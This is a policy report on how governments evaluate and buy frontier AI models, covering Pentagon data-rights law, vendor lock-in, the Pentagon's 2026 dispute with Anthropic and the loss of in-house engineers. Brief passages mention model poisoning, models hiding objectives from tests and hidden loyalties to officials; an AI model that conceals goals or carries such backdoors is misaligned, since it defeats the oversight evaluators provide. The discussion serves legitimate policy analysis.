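| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | Independence; information security; access to classified knowledge | Expensive; does little to build up outside expertise |
| Government evaluator with hired experts | Specialized skills; easy oversight; access to classified knowledge | Expensive; needs coordination |
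| Outside groups with grants | Room for experiments; several groups can check each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| AI company | Great expertise; low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

Choosing who develops a given test would take two steps. The first is to find out who could do it, which depends on skills, money, security clearances and access to models. The second is to ask which of these candidates would be fast, independent enough for the danger involved, and easy to check.

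They would keep tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons in government, because these may need classified information and deep access to the model. To measure how much a model helps people with unclassified biology, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for black-box tests of hacking, because plenty of experts work outside government and the tests require little access.

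The hacking example now looks too optimistic. Outside groups can write good tests, as Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench shows. But to measure what the strongest models can do, evaluators have wanted versions without safeguards and budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An outside group would have to get both from the developer or from a government that already has them.

Cost is a serious argument against doing everything in government. CAISI could spend its whole budget on a few fields and still miss the next risk. Public agencies tend to be slow and cautious, while a startup or university team can try a strange idea and drop it if it fails. Thurnherr and colleagues add that a government institute can become a single point of failure if its funding is cut. Several of the memo's coauthors work for organizations that develop evaluations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, and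 might benefit from a larger market. Their argument is still good, particularly for an institution that can lose its director or its right to publish at short notice.

The best argument for keeping some test development in government is that it teaches staff how to judge other people's tests. Thurnherr and colleagues ask whether and how quickly a public body would notice that a commissioned test did not work. If a hacking test fails to connect properly to the model, for example, every model will look safe. Someone who has built such tests will think to check the connection, but someone who has only managed contracts may pass the score on to a minister. Defense agencies had a similar problem after they let their own engineers go.

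Governments could also divide the work among themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies might run the most sensitive evaluations for the others. This would save smaller countries a great deal of money, but they would depend on another government's access and honesty. In September 2026 even UK AISI, the best-funded of these partners, had to wait while the US government decided what the institute could see.

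## What did the Pentagon learn from buying technical data?

For decades, the US Defense Department has depended on companies to explain the machines it buys from them. Military mechanics need drawings, manuals and repair procedures to maintain a fighter or a submarine, and these usually belong to the contractor. The department gets them under *data rights*, licenses that determine how the government may use and share a contractor's technical data or software. The main statute on data rights dates from 1984. AI evaluators have no comparable rights, so the Pentagon's experience is useful evidence of what a legal right to a company's information can achieve.

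Much of that evidence comes from *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers five weapon systems: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armored vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. GAO picked systems with known data problems, so its cases show how these problems arise but not how common they are. A 2022 Pentagon survey cited by GAO gives some idea of the frequency. It went to more than 200 programs already maintaining equipment in use, and half of those that replied lacked data or rights they needed for in-house maintenance or competitive bidding. Most said they had not been able to solve the problem.

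### Who paid for the development?

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which took effect on February 1, 2026. For products made for the government, the government's license to the technical data generally depends on who paid to develop the item.

| Who paid | License | What the government may do |
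|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited rights | Use, change and share the data for any purpose |
| Both | Government purpose rights | Use the data freely inside government and share it outside for government work, such as competitive bidding; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| The contractor (technical data) | Limited rights | Use the data inside government, but not for manufacturing; share it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
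| The contractor (software) | Restricted rights | Run the program on one computer at a time, with narrow permission to copy, change or share it |

The contractor still owns the data under all four licenses. With a short list of exceptions, officials may not make a company give up rights in privately funded work as a condition of winning a contract.

One weapon can come with several licenses, because officials are supposed to determine who paid for each part, down to the smallest practicable one. If the government paid for a missile's motor and the contractor paid for its guidance system, the Pentagon can give the motor drawings to a rival manufacturer but must keep the guidance drawings to itself. The Pentagon's handbook calls the result "Swiss cheese", according to the Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade*.

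### The exception for maintenance

The Pentagon's rights to technical data generally depend on who paid for the development, but Congress made an exception based on what the data are for. The Pentagon gets unlimited rights to data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation and training, whoever paid. Without this exception, the Air Force could own a privately developed radar and be unable to give the repair manual to an outside repair company. The Pentagon also gets unlimited rights to "form, fit and function" data, which describe a part's dimensions and performance well enough for someone else to supply a replacement that fits.

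The maintenance exception does not cover *detailed manufacturing or process data*, meaning the steps, sequences and conditions a company uses to make something. It would cover instructions for replacing a cracked turbine blade, but not the process for casting a new one. The distinction is harder to make in a workshop, because restoring a worn part may take some of the same steps as making it. Pentagon specialists told GAO that maintenance quite often requires process data, and program officials said this leads to arguments with contractors over what data the government can demand. GAO asked Congress to clarify the law, but by September 2026 it had found no sign that Congress had acted.

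When the standard licenses don't suit either side, the government and the contractor can negotiate their own. The F/A-18 program did this when it bought the last batch of aircraft, and got a full set of technical data divided into three groups. The government can share the first group with anyone. For the second, the manufacturer gets the first chance to do any work involving new or safety-critical parts, and the government can go elsewhere if the manufacturer declines. The third group is 20 system specifications that a few officials may look at on request. The manufacturer has been removing sensitive details from these so they can move into the second group.

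That third group resembles the on-site reading rooms that Charnock and colleagues suggest for AI evaluators. Officials can consult a sensitive document while the company keeps control of it.

### How does the government challenge a restriction?

Contractors have to declare before the contract award which data they intend to restrict, and they must mark those data when they deliver them. The government does not have to accept the claim. A challenge works like this:

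1. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, reviews the restriction before accepting the data and may ask the company to explain it.
2. If the officer has reasonable grounds to doubt the claim, the officer sends a written challenge. Needing the data is not sufficient grounds.
3. The company has 60 days to justify the restriction and can ask for more time.
4. The officer decides, normally within 60 days of the reply. If the company does not reply, the officer rules against the restriction.
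5. The company can appeal. The government usually has to respect the restriction until the appeal is over.

Officers generally have six years to challenge a restriction, counted from the final payment or the delivery of the data, whichever is later. The Air Force missed this deadline on the tail kit of the B61-12 nuclear bomb, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025). The staff who developed and bought the kit accepted restrictions that they could have challenged, and by the time the team that took over its maintenance wanted to challenge them, it was too late.

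A rule in the Federal Register (2025) renamed this procedure from validation of "restrictive markings" to validation of "asserted restrictions". The new name is more accurate because the dispute is about the company's claim, not the marking itself.

### The separate rule for commercial software

The Pentagon normally buys commercial software under the same license offered to the public. Software counts as commercial if it has nongovernmental uses and the company has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. It also counts if the company will put it on the market before the government's delivery date, or if it needs only minor changes for government use.

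Officials may not require the seller to supply technical information that it does not customarily give the public, except information about software changes that the government paid for. They can still ask for more, but the seller can refuse.

The exception for commercial hardware is broader. When the military buys a commercial truck engine, it can require the manufacturer to provide the data needed for repairs, even if other customers don't get that data. Commercial software has no equivalent exception for repair.

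Restrictions on commercial products are also harder to challenge. Officials must presume that the company paid for all the development, and they need specific evidence to show otherwise. The company's failure to answer a challenge is not enough to defeat its claim.

The 2026 rewrite changed these rules less than the word "revolutionary" suggests. A webinar on it, *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, presented it mainly as consolidation and plainer language. The regulations used to cover technical data in one part and software in another. They are now divided into commercial products and everything else, so officials must first decide whether a product is commercial.

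### From a legal right to a finished repair

A right to technical data is of little use if the data never arrive, if nobody notices errors in them, or if mechanics cannot work from them. GAO found all three kinds of problem.

F/A-18 maintainers have tried for more than a decade, without success, to buy the rights to the aircraft's radio-frequency cables from the original manufacturer. That company is still the only one that can make the cables, and it generally repairs them on its own schedule. Officials considered reverse engineering or stockpiling the cables but decided that both would cost too much. Maintainers now take cables from grounded aircraft.

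Reverse engineering is sometimes a good alternative. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* describes how an Army team scanned and printed a prototype fin for a Black Hawk helicopter's external fuel tank in 43 days. The vendor charged $14,000 for a replacement. But a fin is simple to copy, and the Army already had one to scan.

Programs are supposed to work out early which rights they will need. GAO pointed out in 2014 that the F-35 program had no intellectual property strategy, and the program released one in July 2025. Four of the five programs GAO studied now have a strategy, but none of these strategies includes everything Pentagon policy requires.

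The inspector general also found that staff on three of a sample of four Air Force programs could not show how they had decided what data to ask for. Pentagon policy calls for a survey of every department's needs at least six months before the government invites bids, followed by a review board. The rescue helicopter program had held its board by email and telephone and kept no minutes. Staff upgrading the KC-46 tanker's communications thought someone might have done a survey in 2011, but the people who knew had left, and no rule expressly required them to hand over their records.

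The fourth program, for a new airborne command post, did better. Its staff included a virtual model of the aircraft and its parts in the invitation to bid, and each bidder had to return its own version showing the rights it would grant. The winner's model became part of a $13.1 billion contract. The program also benefited from another purpose-based exception, in which Congress entitled the government to government purpose rights in the interfaces between a system's major modules, even when the contractor paid for all the development.

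Even when the government has rights to data, it is only guaranteed to receive the data if the contract also requires the company to hand over a specific item, known as a *data deliverable*. The tail kit contracts included an option to buy the technical data needed to refurbish the kit. In the first development contract, the option came with government purpose rights. The second development contract and the production contract left those rights out, possibly by oversight. Budget cuts kept the Air Force from using the option, and it now depends on the original manufacturer for maintenance.

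The contract also has to specify how detailed the technical data package must be. At the lowest level, the package can consist of sketches and basic text. At the highest, it lets a competent manufacturer build a copy without consulting the original designer. If the contract doesn't specify a level, the company may deliver the sketches and still fulfill the contract.

Checking the deliveries is tedious. On the F/A-18 program, two people sample 5% of the items in each delivery and return the whole delivery if they find an error. They have rejected 80% of deliveries because of improper markings, but the share of documents with errors could be much lower. In a delivery of 200 documents, they would check ten, and if 15% of the documents had errors, they would have an 80% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). The method works well against a careless contractor, but it has only a 5%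 chance of catching a single bad document.

Markings are easier to check than the data themselves, because it takes an engineer to see that a drawing has the wrong dimension. The submarine program has no dedicated reviewers and sends the data it receives to engineers and shipyard supervisors who have other work. It does not check every marking, and its officials said they had trouble verifying that the data were complete and accurate.

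Mistakes in technical data that Pentagon staff miss can take months or years to correct. If staff find a mistake in time, the Pentagon has some leverage, because it can hold back up to 10% of the contract price until the company fixes the data.

Even correct data may not be usable. The official copies that F-35 staff receive are often out of date because the contractor keeps the current versions in its own systems, and the program has to contract for access to them. Maintainers also lack the data to repair serious corrosion without the contractor's help, and they say there are too few contractor staff to help everyone who needs it.

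Meanwhile, the share of time that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Missing data explain only part of the decline. Spare parts are also short, and the hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives that the Pentagon paid the contractor did not achieve the intended readiness.

The Navy hired a qualified repair company to replace a broken hydraulic motor in a crane on a Littoral Combat Ship. The company would not finish the job without the original manufacturer present, so the ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. For some of the ship's other systems, including its diesel engines, the manufacturer has the special tools and spare parts as well as the data, so the Navy could not repair them with the data alone.

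The government sometimes forgets what rights it already has. An Air Force software tool searched old contracts for the F-15 program and found that the government had full rights to a troublesome part. The same tool saved the Global Hawk drone program an estimated $1.75 million in labor. By February 2025, only the team that built the tool could still use it, because no single program would pay for something that helped them all. GAO recommended that the Pentagon's intellectual property specialists assess such tools. The specialists agreed, but said in 2026 that they lacked the resources for a technical analysis.

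### What the Stryker shows about timing

The Army has tried more than once to get unlimited rights to the data for its basic Stryker vehicle, without success. In 2024 it awarded the manufacturer, General Dynamics Land Systems, a five-year technical support contract without competition, at a cost of about $534 million. GAO treats this as a case of *vendor lock-in*, in which the government has to rely on one supplier because switching to another, or doing without, is impossible or too costly.

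The Army took a different approach when it later wanted to add a 30-millimeter gun to some Strykers. It invited companies to compete for the job and told them it would score their bids partly on the data rights they offered. Oshkosh Defense won, and the Army got a complete technical data package for the weapon system and its integration with the vehicle.

This was legal because officials comparing bids can consider how a bidder's restrictions would affect the government. They still can't exclude a bidder for insisting on restrictions it is entitled to.

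The comparison is good evidence that timing matters. Bidders have a reason to offer data while they are competing for a contract, and much less reason once the Army owns thousands of vehicles that only one company can fully support. The $534 million is not the price of the missing data, however, because the Army would have paid somebody to support the vehicles anyway and the two contracts cover different work. The winning bid may also have included a higher price in return for the data.

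The F/A-18 program bought technical data late, but it still had a last batch of aircraft to order. Officials told GAO that options become limited once production stops. One remaining option is a contract clause that lets the government order any data generated under the contract for up to three years after it accepts the last item.

The Stryker upgrade also shows that an agency may lack the staff to review the data it obtains. The integration contract produced at least 1,274 deliverables, and the Army assigned one person to review those specific to the upgrade. Officials were not sure that anyone had reviewed everything the program received.

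### The contractors' case

A company that develops a sensor with its own money may expect to earn much of its return from spare parts and repairs. If the government can give the drawings to a rival, the company will charge more up front or may not bid. *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that companies should keep the intellectual property they create with their own money, particularly because many of their inventions also have commercial uses.

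GAO accepts part of this argument. Officials told GAO that uncertainty early in a program can lead them to ask for more rights than they need, and that excessive demands can raise costs or cause contractors to refuse to bid. GAO does not estimate how often this happens. The Pentagon's policy is to acquire only the data and rights it needs. This is sensible, but it requires staff to predict what will need repair in 20 years.

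ITIF goes further and calls the recent proposals for a military right to repair "a solution in search of a problem". That is hard to reconcile with mechanics stripping cables from grounded jets, or with half of the surveyed programs reporting that they lacked data or rights.

Nearly half the programs in the survey thought the price of the data they wanted was not fair and reasonable. Contractors could reply that the price reflects the repair business they would lose. But a company with no competitor can charge more than that loss, and an official without a good way to value the data cannot tell how much of the price covers the loss.

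The Lexington Institute objects that the Pentagon has no central electronic repository and that different services have bought the same intellectual property twice. GAO also warns that programs may buy rights again because they failed to record the first purchase. These problems are a good reason to keep better records but a weaker reason to buy less data, since a mechanic who needs a particular drawing is no better off if the Pentagon never had it.

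Congress dropped a requirement that contractors supply the data needed for in-house repairs when it finalized its defense bill in December 2025. Both chambers had passed versions of the requirement and the White House supported it, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*. The final bill instead required the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of its weapons' technical data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

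The proposal returned in 2026 in a different form. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reports that a House committee voted to make government purpose rights the default for technical data and software, and to require contractors to provide evidence for any tighter limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed to shift the burden of proof to contractors, but only for noncommercial products, according to language quoted by Defense Daily. Robertson's *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (2026) reports that defense companies warned the bills could weaken protection for their intellectual property, while some legal scholars thought patents and trade secrets would remain safe.

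### Do the defense rules fit AI models?

Developers built most frontier models with private money and sell them to the public. The regulations do not mention model weights, but these models would probably count as commercial software. If the Pentagon bought one under its ordinary rules, it would get the same license as other customers. It could not insist on training logs or internal test results, because developers do not customarily give those to the public. In practice, it would have black-box access and whatever else the developer agreed to provide.

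Paying for a special version of a model would help only a little. An agency that paid to adapt a model for classified work could require documents about the changes but not about the underlying model. The Army is in much the same position with the Stryker, because it has the data for the new gun but still needs General Dynamics to support the base vehicle.

A rule based on who paid for development would therefore give evaluators rights to almost no data. The maintenance exception is a closer precedent, because it depends on what the government needs the data for. Congress accepted that the armed forces could not do their job without certain information, and gave them rights to it even when a contractor had paid for development. Evaluators can make the same argument about testing a model for dangerous capabilities. But a right to data for evaluation would be new, since commercial software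 has no exception even for repair.

Any such exception would need careful wording, because the defense version excludes process data and many of an evaluator's most important questions are about how the company made the model. For example, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning during training, and rights modeled on the maintenance exception might not have covered the records of that. If the exception did cover process data, developers would object that their training methods are trade secrets.

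Under noncommercial defense contracts, the government gets unlimited rights in test data if the contract specified the test as part of the work. This rule would help a government that commissioned a safety test from a developer, but it would not cover tests the developer had already run on its own initiative, which are the most likely to contain results the company would rather not publish.

Defense procedures are also too slow for AI evaluation. A challenge to a restriction can take 120 days before any extension or appeal. The Air Force can tolerate that delay because its aircraft fly for decades, but AI evaluators may have only days or weeks with a model before its release.

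The F-35's outdated files suggest that giving evaluators documents once would not be enough either. Documents about a model's filters and settings would go out of date much faster than aircraft drawings. Continuing access to the developer's own systems would keep evaluators up to date, but they would then depend on the company to maintain that access.

The Pentagon is a customer, often the main one, so it can favor a bidder that offers more data. CAISI and UK AISI lack this bargaining power because they mostly test models they are not buying. Other parts of their governments do buy AI models and could ask for the data on the evaluators' behalf.

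## How does vendor lock-in weaken a government that buys the models it tests?

A government has the most power over an AI company just before it signs a contract, while it can still choose a rival. After signing, government staff build software around the model, learn to work with it and take it through security approval. They would have to repeat much of this work to switch to another model. Vendor lock-in can develop this way without any misconduct by the supplier, as it did with the Army's Stryker vehicles. If the government also tests models, lock-in makes it harder to act on a bad result.

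### What does it cost to leave?

In a hypothetical example, an agency's contract with company A is ending, and the agency needs a model for three more years. Company B offers one for $8 million a year. Switching would cost $4 million to rewrite and retest software, $2 million to retrain staff and $3 million for security approval, or $9 million in total. Choosing B would cost $33 million over the three years, so A can charge almost $11 million a year and still be cheaper. Before the first contract, the agency had no switching costs, so A would have had to match B's $8 million a year.

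If *p* is the rival's annual price, *S* the switching cost and *T* the length of the new contract in years, the most that the current supplier can charge is

p + S/T = 8 + 9/3 = 11 (million dollars a year).

The same arithmetic applies to a bad test result. Suppose A keeps its price at $8 million, and an evaluator finds that A's model makes mistakes that cost the agency $2 million a year. Over three years the agency would lose $6 million by staying and $9 million by leaving. An agency that considers only its own budget, and not harm to other people, will stay, and it may prefer that nobody publish the finding.

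Switching vendors takes time as well as money. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A rival that had not started that process could not take over classified work quickly.

### When the tester is also a customer

The Pentagon at first divided its business among several developers. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025), though actual spending may have been much lower. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced a new deal to supply the Pentagon, which was then breaking with Anthropic.

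The General Services Administration also buys models for civilian agencies. It signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. The essay points out that the executive branch buys frontier models, evaluates them, and controls chip export licenses and antitrust cases that matter to their developers. It warns that companies may learn to build whatever the evaluator prefers, perhaps even models with a hidden loyalty to particular officials, and recommends that Congress set up an evaluator outside the executive branch. Hidden loyalties are speculative, but the executive branch's roles create a conflict of interest even without them.

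The NSA runs the government's benchmark of models' hacking skills, and journalists reported in April 2026 that it had also begun using Anthropic's Mythos. If its analysts come to rely on that model, a tester who finds a serious flaw in it will make trouble for colleagues. There is no public evidence that the NSA has softened a finding for this reason, but its results are secret, so outsiders would probably not know.

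A customer wants to hear about flaws that affect its own work. A commander, for example, needs to know if a model misreads maps. The customer has less incentive to learn about flaws that mainly hurt other people, such as a weak safeguard that lets a member of the public get help with a weapon. Fixing that safeguard would do little for the commander's work and might interrupt it.

Developers who want contracts have reasons to cooperate with government testers. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before it let anyone outside the company use it, and later gave government partners access. It did this while suing much of the federal government. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that developers also have another motive, because a company whose models are regularly tested can tell an official who wants a secret favor that somebody would detect it. But companies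 will tend to cooperate most with agencies that have large budgets or power over their business. CAISI has a small budget, so it has little to offer as a customer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defense contractors also built Claude into their own products. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a human decision.

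In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that, based on the company's training and testing, Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

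The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called it in real time. He also said that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the executive's questions to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

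On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology, and on March 3 Hegseth signed the designation.

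How quickly each agency dropped Claude gives a rough idea of how dependent it was. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported in April that the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran. Office workers can switch to another chatbot, but a military unit may also have to replace the software around the model. Ordinary caution about changing systems during a war may explain some of the difference.

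The dispute over contract terms also affected agencies that work on AI safety. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The court record does not show whether this affected the classifier. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products. A preliminary injunction on March 26 temporarily restored the earlier position, but it did not cover the second law the Pentagon had used.

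### The two rulings

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
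| Ruling | August 27, 2026: a federal judge in California set the designation aside | September 25, 2026: the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. The Pentagon had first warned that the company might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. But Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

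The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. Lin found no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would miss the poisoning. Government lawyers had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their main remaining argument was that they distrusted Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that the company had no remote off switch but reasoned that it reshapes Claude with each new version. The Pentagon would need those versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems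 that remain trapped in amber".

The court therefore accepted that a supplier's continuing influence over its model can be a national security risk, even if the supplier is honest about it. It also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that military planning becomes uncertain when a company supplies critical AI but reserves control over lawful uses of it. His argument is strongest where the military is already locked in, because a commander with no ready substitute cannot easily work around a refusal.

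Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern for other technology suppliers.

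The research on hidden objectives gives the Pentagon's technical worry more support than Lin allowed. The tests she described compare a model's answers with expected behavior, and the experiments with deliberately weakened models showed how easily such tests can miss what a model conceals. They can miss it in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI too, and excluding one supplier does not help the Pentagon inspect the others' models. The worry is a better argument for asking every supplier for training records.

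Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin pointed out that existing rules already restrict subcontractors in some circumstances, and found no explanation in the record for why those rules would not be enough.

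As of November 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

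### Who wrote the risk assessment?

The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before a Section 3252 designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. In his four-page memo, he described the risk as growing from "potentially manageable" to unacceptable during the talks, partly because Anthropic had become more hostile in the press, which would not make a flaw in its model any worse. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

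Lock-in gives a buyer a reason to understate the risks of a model it needs. Michael's memo suggests that a buyer may also overstate those risks when it wants better terms. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion, so the judges disagree about how much the memo should count against it. Even so, someone negotiating a contract with a company should not write the safety assessment of its product.

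The dispute could also make developers less candid. Anthropic told a customer that its product was not reliable enough for a particular use, which is the kind of warning an evaluator wants developers to volunteer. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a company can still give the warning as long as it then signs the contract, but a cautious company might decide it is safer to sign without giving the warning.

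### Does a second supplier help?

Defense agencies often deal with lock-in by paying for a second supplier. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine sometimes stalled in flight, and parts wore out too soon. Air Force officials thought the company was slow to fix these problems without extra payment, but they had no other supplier. In 1979 the military began paying General Electric to adapt a bomber engine for fighters.

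The Air Force then made the two companies compete for shares of each year's order. General Electric won about three-quarters of the engines for fiscal year 1985. Pratt & Whitney, which kept the rest, offered an improved engine and better warranties. GAO told Congress in 2007 that, according to Air Force figures for the first four years, competition had cut purchase costs by almost 30% and total lifetime costs by about 21%. Those savings are measured against earlier estimates, so they depend on how accurate the estimates were.

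This required the Air Force to pay for development, a second set of spare parts and tools, and separate training for mechanics. Such spending is hard to defend year after year. The Pentagon canceled a second engine for the F-35 in 2011, after roughly $3 billion of work, and the aircraft has depended on Pratt & Whitney for its engines since.

A second AI supplier should be cheaper to find, because rival companies have already developed their models with private money. The Pentagon had three other suppliers under contract when it fell out with Anthropic, and Hegseth mentioned them at the February meeting. But a contract with a rival is not enough if all the agency's software works only with the first company's model. The agency also has to keep the rival's model approved and running on some real tasks.

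In the earlier illustration, suppose the agency spends $1 million a year on this, and its switching cost falls from $9 million to $3 million. Company A can then charge at most $9 million a year instead of $11 million. Over three years, the agency would spend $3 million and could save up to $6 million. It would also leave over the flaw that was costing it $6 million, because switching would cost only $3 million.

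A second supplier can therefore help an evaluator indirectly, by making it easier for the government to accept bad news about a model, but it cannot help the evaluator get that news. General Electric could supply an engine that did the same job as Pratt & Whitney's, but OpenAI cannot provide Claude's weights, training records or a version of Claude without safeguards. An evaluator testing Claude depends on Anthropic for these, however many other models the government buys.

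A rival may not have an equally good model either. In April 2026, less than two months after Trump said the government would not do business with Anthropic again, the White House budget office was reportedly preparing to let agencies use the company's Mythos model.

### Modular designs and the government's own records

*Modular open systems* have separate parts that connect through published interfaces, so a buyer can replace one part without redesigning the rest. A 2016 law requires major new weapon programs to use this approach as far as practicable. GAO reported in 2025 that 14 of the 20 programs it examined used it at least to some extent, while others cited the extra cost and design time.

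An agency could do something similar with AI by putting its own software between its staff and the model. The software would hold the documents, permissions and records of use, and send each request to whichever approved model the agency chose. When the Pentagon announced its 2025 awards, it was already offering staff several models through an Army workspace run on a private company's platform. That arrangement makes the model easier to replace, but it can make the agency dependent on the company that runs the platform.

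Models are also less interchangeable than the word "module" suggests. Two models can accept the same request and make quite different mistakes, so before switching, the agency would have to test each one on its own tasks. It could keep a set of past tasks and run every new version on them.

With suitable clearance and privacy rules, government evaluators could use those records to make their tests more realistic and to look for rare failures. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, so the government has information about this use of the model that the developer lacks.

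An installed model stays the same until someone replaces it, so Pentagon testers can be more confident than most that they are examining the version in use. A modular design can preserve that advantage by letting the agency keep using the old version while it tests the new one. Neither version comes with an account of how the developer trained it, so the government would still have to ask for one, preferably as a condition of purchase.

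## What happened when defense agencies gave up their own engineers and testers?

A supplier's records help a government only if someone on the government's staff can tell what is missing. In the 1990s and 2000s, two large American military programs handed contractors much of the work that government engineers had done, and official reviewers later examined the results. In 2025, the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in its independent office that checks weapons tests.

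### Why does a buyer need engineers?

A contractor can design a satellite, but the buyer has to decide what the military needs it to see and how much a sharper picture is worth. The buyer needs engineers who can tell which of those requirements are affordable, and later it has to judge whether the work is on track.

The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a set of missile-warning satellites, passed its critical design review in August 2001 with only half of its design drawings finished, whereas successful programs typically have 90% finished. An engineer would question approving a design at that stage, while an official with a checklist could simply record that the review had taken place.

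Buyers also need engineers to challenge a contractor's explanations. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) drew on interviews with more than 40 people involved in military space programs. Interviewees said program managers often could not tell what lay behind a contractor's proposal, partly because contractors were unlikely to volunteer the technical risks. They also said some managers lacked the experience to stand up to a contractor that was running a project badly.

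### The missile-warning satellites

The Air Force began SBIRS in 1996 under a policy called *total system performance responsibility*, which made the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, responsible for integrating the whole system and meeting the government's specifications. The policy replaced government "oversight" with "insight", meaning officials could watch the work but had less authority to direct it. It was supposed to produce large savings.

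The government was losing engineers at the same time. In 1992 the Air Force's space acquisition center had 1,428 authorized posts for officers in engineering and management. By 2003 it had 856, and the number of lieutenants among them had risen from 76 to 315. The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), which reports these figures, concluded that the government's engineers could no longer properly assess requirements, risks or contractors' designs.

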